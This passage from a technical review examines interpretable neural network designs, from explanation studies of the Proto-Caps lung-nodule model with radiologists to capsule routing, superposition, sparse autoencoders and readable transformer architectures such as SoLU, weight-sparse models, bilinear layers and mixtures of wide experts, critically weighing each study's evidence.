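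Each radiologist judged 36 nodules in a questionnaire, with no time limit. Every case showed the nodule and the model's malignancy prediction. Twelve cases showed nothing else, twelve added scores for sphericity, margin, texture and spiculation, and twelve added both the scores and the prototype images. The model was wrong in half the cases in each group. For each nodule, the radiologists rated its malignancy, their own certainty and their confidence in the model.

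| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy with scores | Higher than with the prediction alone | About the same as with the prediction alone |
| Radiologists' accuracy with scores and prototypes | Highest of the three | Lower than with the prediction alone |
| Confidence in the model | About the same with or without explanations | Tended to rise as explanations were added |

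The explanations therefore made the radiologists more likely to follow the model, whether or not it was right. The study did not measure reliance separately, but lower accuracy and higher confidence on the wrong predictions both suggest over-reliance. Gallée and colleagues reach the same conclusion and note that Bansal and co-authors found a similar pattern in text tasks.

The radiologists' opinions were more favourable and would not have revealed the harm on their own. Five of the six said the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the prototypes did. Three thought the scores made their work easier, and four thought the prototypes did. Some described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of the criteria to check. Three thought beginners would benefit, though the radiologists also warned that beginners might rely too much on the model.

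The effects are hard to quantify because the study presents them as box plots, and each combination of explanation and correctness rests on only six nodules, or 36 answers. Each nodule appeared with only one type of explanation, and the researchers do not mention varying the pairing between participants. If they did not, differences in difficulty between nodules could explain part of the result. The radiologists saw the model's prediction in every case, so the study cannot show whether the model helped them. They also saw a single flat image with fixed contrast and no patient history, which may have made them easier to influence.

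Making the model wrong half the time was sensible for studying errors, but in normal use it is wrong far less often. At 93% accuracy, it is right about 13 times for every error, so explanations could still raise overall accuracy. But a second reader is there mainly to catch the model's errors, and the explanations seem to make that harder.

In *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, which describes a successor to Proto-Caps, Gallée, Beer and Götz (2025) cite the increased trust as support for this kind of explanation. In the original study, however, confidence rose only when the model was wrong. Gallée and colleagues acknowledge that the clinical benefit of their new model has not yet been established.

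*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a later, preliminary evaluation of ProtoPNet with one radiologist. ProtoPNet has no capsules, and its predictions are explained with patches from training images. The radiologist judged 20 of 30 highlighted patches to be clinically similar to the matching examples. She found the explanations convincing for 89% of the masses classified as malignant, but for only 50% of those classified as benign. These ratings measure whether an explanation seems reasonable, which was a poor predictor of whether it helped in the Proto-Caps study.

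### Do the labels or the capsules help?

Gallée and colleagues trained Proto-Caps with fewer attribute labels, which separates the two to some extent:

| Nodules with attribute labels | Average attribute accuracy | Malignancy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| 1% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| None | – | 92.4% |

Without attribute labels, the network diagnosed almost as accurately, but the researchers say that people could no longer understand its capsules, so the capsule architecture alone did not produce readable attributes. Relatively few labels may be enough. *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact* (2025) trained an image generator with only 20 attribute-labelled nodules and used its synthetic images to train a classifier. This raised attribute accuracy by 13.4% over training on the small labelled set alone.

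The opposite test keeps the labels and removes the capsules. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with an ordinary network. One layer predicts the attributes, and the next predicts the diagnosis from those predictions alone. Gallée and colleagues trained one on the eight lung attributes and compared it with Proto-Caps and their new model, HierViT, which replaces the capsules with a vision transformer.

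| Model | Average of the six X-Caps attributes | Average of all eight | Malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Caps | 83.2% | – | 86.4% |
| Proto-Caps | 90.6% | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 93.4% | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| HierViT | 94.1% | 95.0% | 94.8% |

Both networks without capsules predict the attributes better than Proto-Caps, so capsules are not necessary for this. Proto-Caps leads the concept bottleneck by 1.4 points on malignancy, but accuracy varied by about as much between the five test splits. The comparison is also uneven. The capsule results come from the earlier papers, which prepared the data differently. HierViT started from weights trained on ImageNet and used images of 224×224 pixels, compared with 32×32 for Proto-Caps.

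A fairer comparison would give every architecture the same images and labels. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025) come closest in *FunnyNodules*, where they trained five networks on artificial nodules with six known attributes and a known rule for the class. Two of these, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, are ordinary convolutional networks that predict the attributes and the class side by side. The table shows how often each network's predicted class was within one point of the true one.

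| Network | 100 training images | 500 | 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| HierViT | 84.8% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Proto-Caps | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck | 47.8% | 49.8% | 95.2% |

Proto-Caps shows no advantage over the ordinary ResNet, and with 100 training images it does worse. It does much better than the concept bottleneck on small training sets, but the bottleneck's weakness seems to lie in its last step, which predicts the class from the attributes. According to the published scores, the bottleneck still predicted the attributes with about 87% accuracy after training on 100 images. Under part of the class rule, a round shape raises the class score if the nodule has internal structure and lowers it otherwise. A single linear layer on the attribute scores, like the one in the lung experiment, cannot represent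 this reversal exactly.

Gallée and colleagues did not tune the networks for this data and say they did not aim to rank them. The networks also differ in size, training loss and use of prototypes, so even this experiment does not isolate the effect of the capsules. A stricter test would replace the eight capsules in Proto-Caps with eight ordinary groups of 16 neurons and leave the labels, prototypes and loss unchanged.

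The artificial nodules also let researchers test whether a network learned the right rule. Gallée and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and compared the change in the prediction with the correct change. Raising spiculation from 1 to 5 should raise the class by 1.4 on average, and it raised HierViT's prediction by 1.6. But the networks generally handled roundness correctly only in nodules without internal structure. A network can therefore predict attributes and classes well and still combine the attributes incorrectly, which a list of attribute scores would not show.

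### Explanations from routing weights

In *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018) propose a way to explain a capsule network without attribute labels, by following the coupling coefficients from a class capsule back to the parts that support it. They argue that routing drives the coefficients of irrelevant parts towards zero, so the remaining links form a "relevance path" without any extra calculation. They also suggest using the capsule vectors to explain a rejection. If the capsules for the eyes, nose and mouth are all active but the face capsule is not, the parts are probably arranged wrongly.

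Their experiments on MNIST do not test this path. They varied the two coordinates of each digit capsule and found that thickness and shape changed together. They also examined misclassified digits and found that the correct class nearly always had the second-longest vector. Neither result depends on which links had large coefficients.

The coefficients may not even single out a path. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* measures how decisive they are with a T-score:

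$$T = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln J}$$

Here H is the average entropy of a lower capsule's coefficients and J is the number of higher capsules. The score is 1 if every part has one parent and 0 if every part divides its weight equally among the higher capsules. Dynamic routing scored between 0.01 and 0.02 on three data sets, and EM routing between 0.23 and 0.31. With ten higher capsules, a score of 0.02 could mean that the strongest link gets 20% of the weight and the other nine about 9% each. In networks where routing is also nearly static, the path would be much the same for every image.

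Even a decisive link matters little if its vote is short or points the wrong way. The contribution of lower capsule i to the length of the input s<sub>j</sub> is

$$c_{ij}\, \frac{\hat{u}_{j|i} \cdot s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

and these contributions add up exactly to the length of s<sub>j</sub>. A link with a coefficient of 0.9 and a vote of length 0.1 contributes at most 0.09. A link with a coefficient of 0.2 and a vote of length 2 in the right direction contributes 0.4, although a trace based on coefficients would rank it lower.

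A convincing test would remove the capsules on the path, run the network again and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing the same number of random capsules. A second test would replace the coefficients with those from another image. If the prediction stayed the same, the path could not explain what was specific to the first image. A third test would use images with known parts, made in the same way as the artificial nodules, to check whether the path leads to the right parts.

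Reconstructing a capsule's contents with the decoder cannot replace these tests. In one of the γ-capsule networks, trained on pictures of clothing, the sneaker capsule responded to almost any input, including images of no particular object, but the decoder's reconstructions did not show this fault.

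## Transformers built for easier interpretation

Capsule networks did not scale to large data sets, but researchers returned to the aim of a readable internal code with language models. These are transformers that read a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, the network keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that its layers update. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, and feed-forward layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) process each vector separately. Several groups have changed parts of this architecture so that each neuron, group of neurons or weight has a single meaning. Unlike capsule networks, these designs are not meant to build a parse tree of parts and wholes.

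### More features than neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron in a vision network that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They find such neurons especially common in language models. Their preferred explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

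Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three features: text about music, German text and computer code. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads each feature by taking the scalar product of the first layer's output with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with 0.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Music reading | German reading | Code reading |
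|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| German | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| German text about music | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The later layer recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone, even though neuron 1 activates for all three. Errors appear only when features occur together, as in the last row. If that happens rarely, representing the extra feature is worth the occasional error.

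Superposition is a harder problem than a rotated capsule, because rotating the capsule back would make every coordinate readable, but no rotation can give three features a coordinate each when there are only two. Unlike a capsule, an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which rules out most rotations. Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages features to line up with neurons, but that the benefit of storing more features can outweigh this pressure.

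The usual remedy is to separate the features after training with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small network takes a vector x from inside the finished model and rebuilds it from a much longer list of numbers h, most of which are 0. A common form of its loss is

$$\|x - Dh\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The penalty, weighted by λ, keeps most features inactive. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations. In the example above, an SAE with three features could recover music, German and code from the two neurons.

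Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are often easy to describe but hard to trace through the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. An SAE also reconstructs the model's activations only approximately, so its features can miss part of the model's computation. These problems are the main argument for training a model whose own units are interpretable.

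### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, changed only the function that each MLP layer applies to its neurons. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax over the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). It turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which also has length 4, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. SoLU therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron.

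This change alone made language models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size. With it, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

To test interpretability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model it was. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages that strongly activated it and spent one or two minutes looking for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They found one for about 35% of neurons in ordinary models with 1 to 40 layers and about 60% in the corresponding SoLU models. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of only about five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the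 extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU did not produce the whole gain.

The LayerNorm also weakens the result because it enlarges the small, spread-out vectors that SoLU had suppressed, so later layers can still use them. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU may therefore make some features readable while hiding others in small activations. They checked one neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by hand, and found that its weak activations included many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm. This was an informal check of a single neuron, but it fits the models' performance, which fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm allowed it again.

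Elhage and colleagues also later decided that their interpretability test was not a good guide for choosing architectures. The test relied on each neuron's strongest activations, which reveal little about what the neuron does when it is weakly active, especially in a design that encourages strong activations to have one meaning.

### Many small experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs. Developers mainly use this design to give a model more weights without much more computation, but it could also make the model easier to interpret if each expert handled one subject.

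*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea much further than usual, with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate networks would be impractical, so the model builds experts from shared components, and the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. For example, 512 first halves and 512 second halves can form 262,144 different pairs.

Park and colleagues report that they could remove knowledge of a subject or a language, or reduce toxic output, without harming general performance. This is evidence that the knowledge is concentrated in particular experts, but a subject could still occupy thousands of them, and an expert could serve more than one subject. Interpreting how the model processes even one word can also mean examining many experts. In an example on Park and colleagues' code page, "of" activated 11 experts and "County" 102.

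Ordinary MoE models may already have some of this advantage. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares them with dense models, which use all their weights for every token, by training simple classifiers called probes to detect a concept from a limited number of neurons. In MoE models, the best single neuron was often almost as good as a larger group, whereas single neurons in dense models did much worse. A probe's success shows that a neuron tracks a concept, but the neuron might also respond to things absent from the test data.

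### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the connections readable as well as the neurons. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, from all of them to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many coordinates of the residual stream. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

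The models learned from Python code. To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still perform it. The method has three steps:

1. Give every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) a switch. A node that is off keeps its average value on ordinary text.
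2. Train the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of active nodes, until the loss reaches 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.
3. Count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over all 20 tasks.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same training loss. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

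The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the whole network, so a person could plausibly trace them without knowing the task in advance. A circuit that counts nested brackets is more complex. Its main channels have 283 connections, and further components add 1,217.

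The bracket circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If two of the first 10 tokens carry a signal of 1, the average is 0.2, but after 30 more tokens without brackets it falls to 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. The successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible description would be, because they had not used this behaviour to find the circuit.

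At a fixed model size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping that number fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the capability of the best dense ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a comment by a member of the team, describes having to train a special model as a drawback they accept to get cleaner circuits.

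A sparse model might be used to explain a dense one by training it alongside the dense model, with small networks that translate between their activations. In a first test, changing the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark opened a string made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar change to a representation of how a line of code began had a weaker effect.

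### Small circuits can be misleading

Drori (2026) independently repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The main result mostly held. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two pronoun tasks, but on a task about question marks, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

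Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full model was doing. In one test, the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", in places where neither word made sense. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the normal task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can evidently create behaviour that the model never learned by switching off the right nodes.

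Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The sentences used in the search always paired names of different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. The full model chose the correct pronoun for 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, so they must have relied on the shortcut. In other circuits, individual nodes responded to different things than they did in the full model.

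Drori replaced inactive nodes with zero instead of their average value. This made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful, so the original circuits may have fewer of these faults. Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training has failed. The finding still weakens the 16-fold result, because a smaller circuit only helps people understand the full model if the model actually works the way the circuit does.

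### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by testing single weights instead of circuits. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 candidate rules from those passages for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function.

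To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is only 0.0001 with the weight restored where the rule applies, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If the increase is 0.0008 with the weight restored everywhere else, the opposite of the rule recovers 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions.

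The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight counts only if its rule worked reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
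| Pythia-70m (ordinary dense model) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the share of reliably explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. This supports the claim that sparse training makes models more readable, and the evidence does not depend on the disputed circuits. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation, and the explanations that were found describe when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

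Part of the gap may arise because removing a single weight from a dense model rarely changes the loss much, so noise can easily hide any pattern. A low score means the model is hard to understand weight by weight, but its features could still be meaningful in some other set of directions.

### Bilinear layers

The nonlinear function in an ordinary MLP makes its weights hard to interpret, because a neuron's effect depends on whether the input switches it on. A bilinear layer has no such function and instead multiplies two linear projections of the input, coordinate by coordinate:

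$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Output k is therefore (w<sub>k</sub> · x)(v<sub>k</sub> · x), where w<sub>k</sub> and v<sub>k</sub> are rows of W and V. Multiplying their entries pairwise gives a matrix of the effects of every pair of inputs. For w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the output is (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) = x<sub>1</sub>² − x<sub>2</sub>². Both rows mix the inputs, but the matrix shows that the inputs do not interact. Pearce and co-authors had already used such matrices to analyse networks directly from their weights.

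Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, argue that bilinear layers also learn separate components separately. Let Q be the layer's matrix for a task and Q* the correct matrix, which consists of perpendicular components with strengths s<sub>i</sub>. With a squared error and very small training steps, the learned strength c<sub>i</sub> of each component changes at the rate

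$$\dot{c}_i = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)(c_i - s_i)$$

where a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> measure how strongly the current weights already represent component i. No other component appears in the equation, so retraining with one strength set to zero should remove that component and leave the rest alone.

The derivation assumes that the weights start small and that the learned components already line up with the correct ones. It also leaves the rotation problem partly unsolved, because the matrix does not determine a unique pair of directions for two equally strong components.

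Nema and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial tasks, using networks of equal size. Their comparison included the gated units SwiGLU and GeGLU, which also multiply two projections but apply a nonlinear function to one of them.

| Task | Bilinear and gated layers | ReLU, tanh and sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the sum of two unrelated products, then keep only one | The remaining product stays near its correct strength of 60 | About 30 |
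| Learn to move one step round a cycle of 400 points, then apply the step repeatedly | Bilinear accurate for about 80 steps, gated units for slightly fewer | Fewer than 10 steps |
| Predict an object's rotation over 200 steps | The orientation vector keeps a length of about 1 | The length becomes unstable |

In the main unlearning test, the input had three parts and the target was the sum of two terms, one combining parts 1 and 2 and the other combining parts 2 and 3. Nema and colleagues removed the neurons that contributed most to the first term. In the bilinear network, they could remove nearly all of that term and keep more than 90% of the accuracy on the second. In the ReLU network, accuracy on both terms fell together because most neurons responded to all three parts.

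This is a clear example of architecture separating functions that share an input. However, every target in the unlearning tests was a sum of products, which is exactly what a bilinear layer computes. On the first task in the table, the ReLU network never reached the correct strength, so it may have been worse at learning the task as well as at separating the two products.

Nema and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to language. Many language models use gated units, and researchers still train SAEs to interpret them, so multiplication alone probably does not prevent superposition.

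### Separation during training or afterwards

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad et al., 2026) compares a readable architecture directly with SAEs. In an ordinary MoE layer, the router separates the experts, but they all write to the same coordinates. Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) gives each expert its own coordinate. The layer has 768 experts, each of which reads the whole residual vector and computes one number. The router picks 38 of them for each token, and the other 730 coordinates receive nothing from that layer.

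In a small task with 32 hidden causes, the routers of both MoE designs learned to choose experts according to the cause, and both networks predicted equally well. But MoWE concentrated the causes in fewer coordinates, because the outputs of different experts could not overlap.

Mankash and colleagues then trained language models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. A separate language model described each coordinate from 20 passages that strongly activated it and judged how well the description fitted 20 others. If r is the average fit and q is the fit of a description borrowed from another coordinate, the score is

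$$\frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

A fit of 0.7 with a borrowed fit of 0.4 gives a score of 0.5. The researchers also trained TopK SAEs on the same vectors, with 12,288 features, of which 38 could be active at once.

| Model | Prediction loss | Score of the model's own coordinates | Score of SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Standard MoE | 2.22 | 0.268 | – |

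MoWE's own coordinates scored slightly higher (0.523) than the SAE features of the dense model (0.489), without any further training. The SAE features of the MoWE model scored higher still (0.556), so the two methods work well together. These differences are small, and Mankash and colleagues scored only one trained model of each type. Their score is also based only on strong activations, the same weakness that Elhage and colleagues found in their own test.

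Standard MoE had the least readable coordinates. This seems to contradict *The Expert Strikes Back*, but the two studies took measurements at different places in the network. A neuron inside an expert can have a clear meaning even if the layer then mixes that expert's output with the output of others.

MoWE appears to predict no worse than the dense model with about the same amount of computation per token, but it stores 2.6 times as many weights. Standard MoE predicts much better than either. Its loss is about 0.2 lower than MoWE's, which means that MoWE typically gives the correct next token a probability about 18% lower. Standard MoE also had 33% more weights and used 3% more computation, so separate outputs may not explain the whole gap.

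Mankash and colleagues also used the coordinates to change the model's behaviour. Adding seven coordinate values from the prompt "A right angle is 90" to "A rectangle has four" changed the next word from "sides" to "degrees". In another test, they detected requests about making explosives and added seven stored values from a refusal. The next word began a refusal for 99 of 100 such requests and for nine of 100 harmless ones. The same method produced only two refusals in the dense model. They did not test steering with SAE features, so it is unclear whether an SAE would have worked as well.

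Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether either route is always necessary. They report that the MLP neurons of language models are already as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and they trace circuits directly in the neurons. The few neurons in a sparse circuit can still each have several functions, but a new architecture that produces small circuits should also beat this simpler method on an ordinary model.
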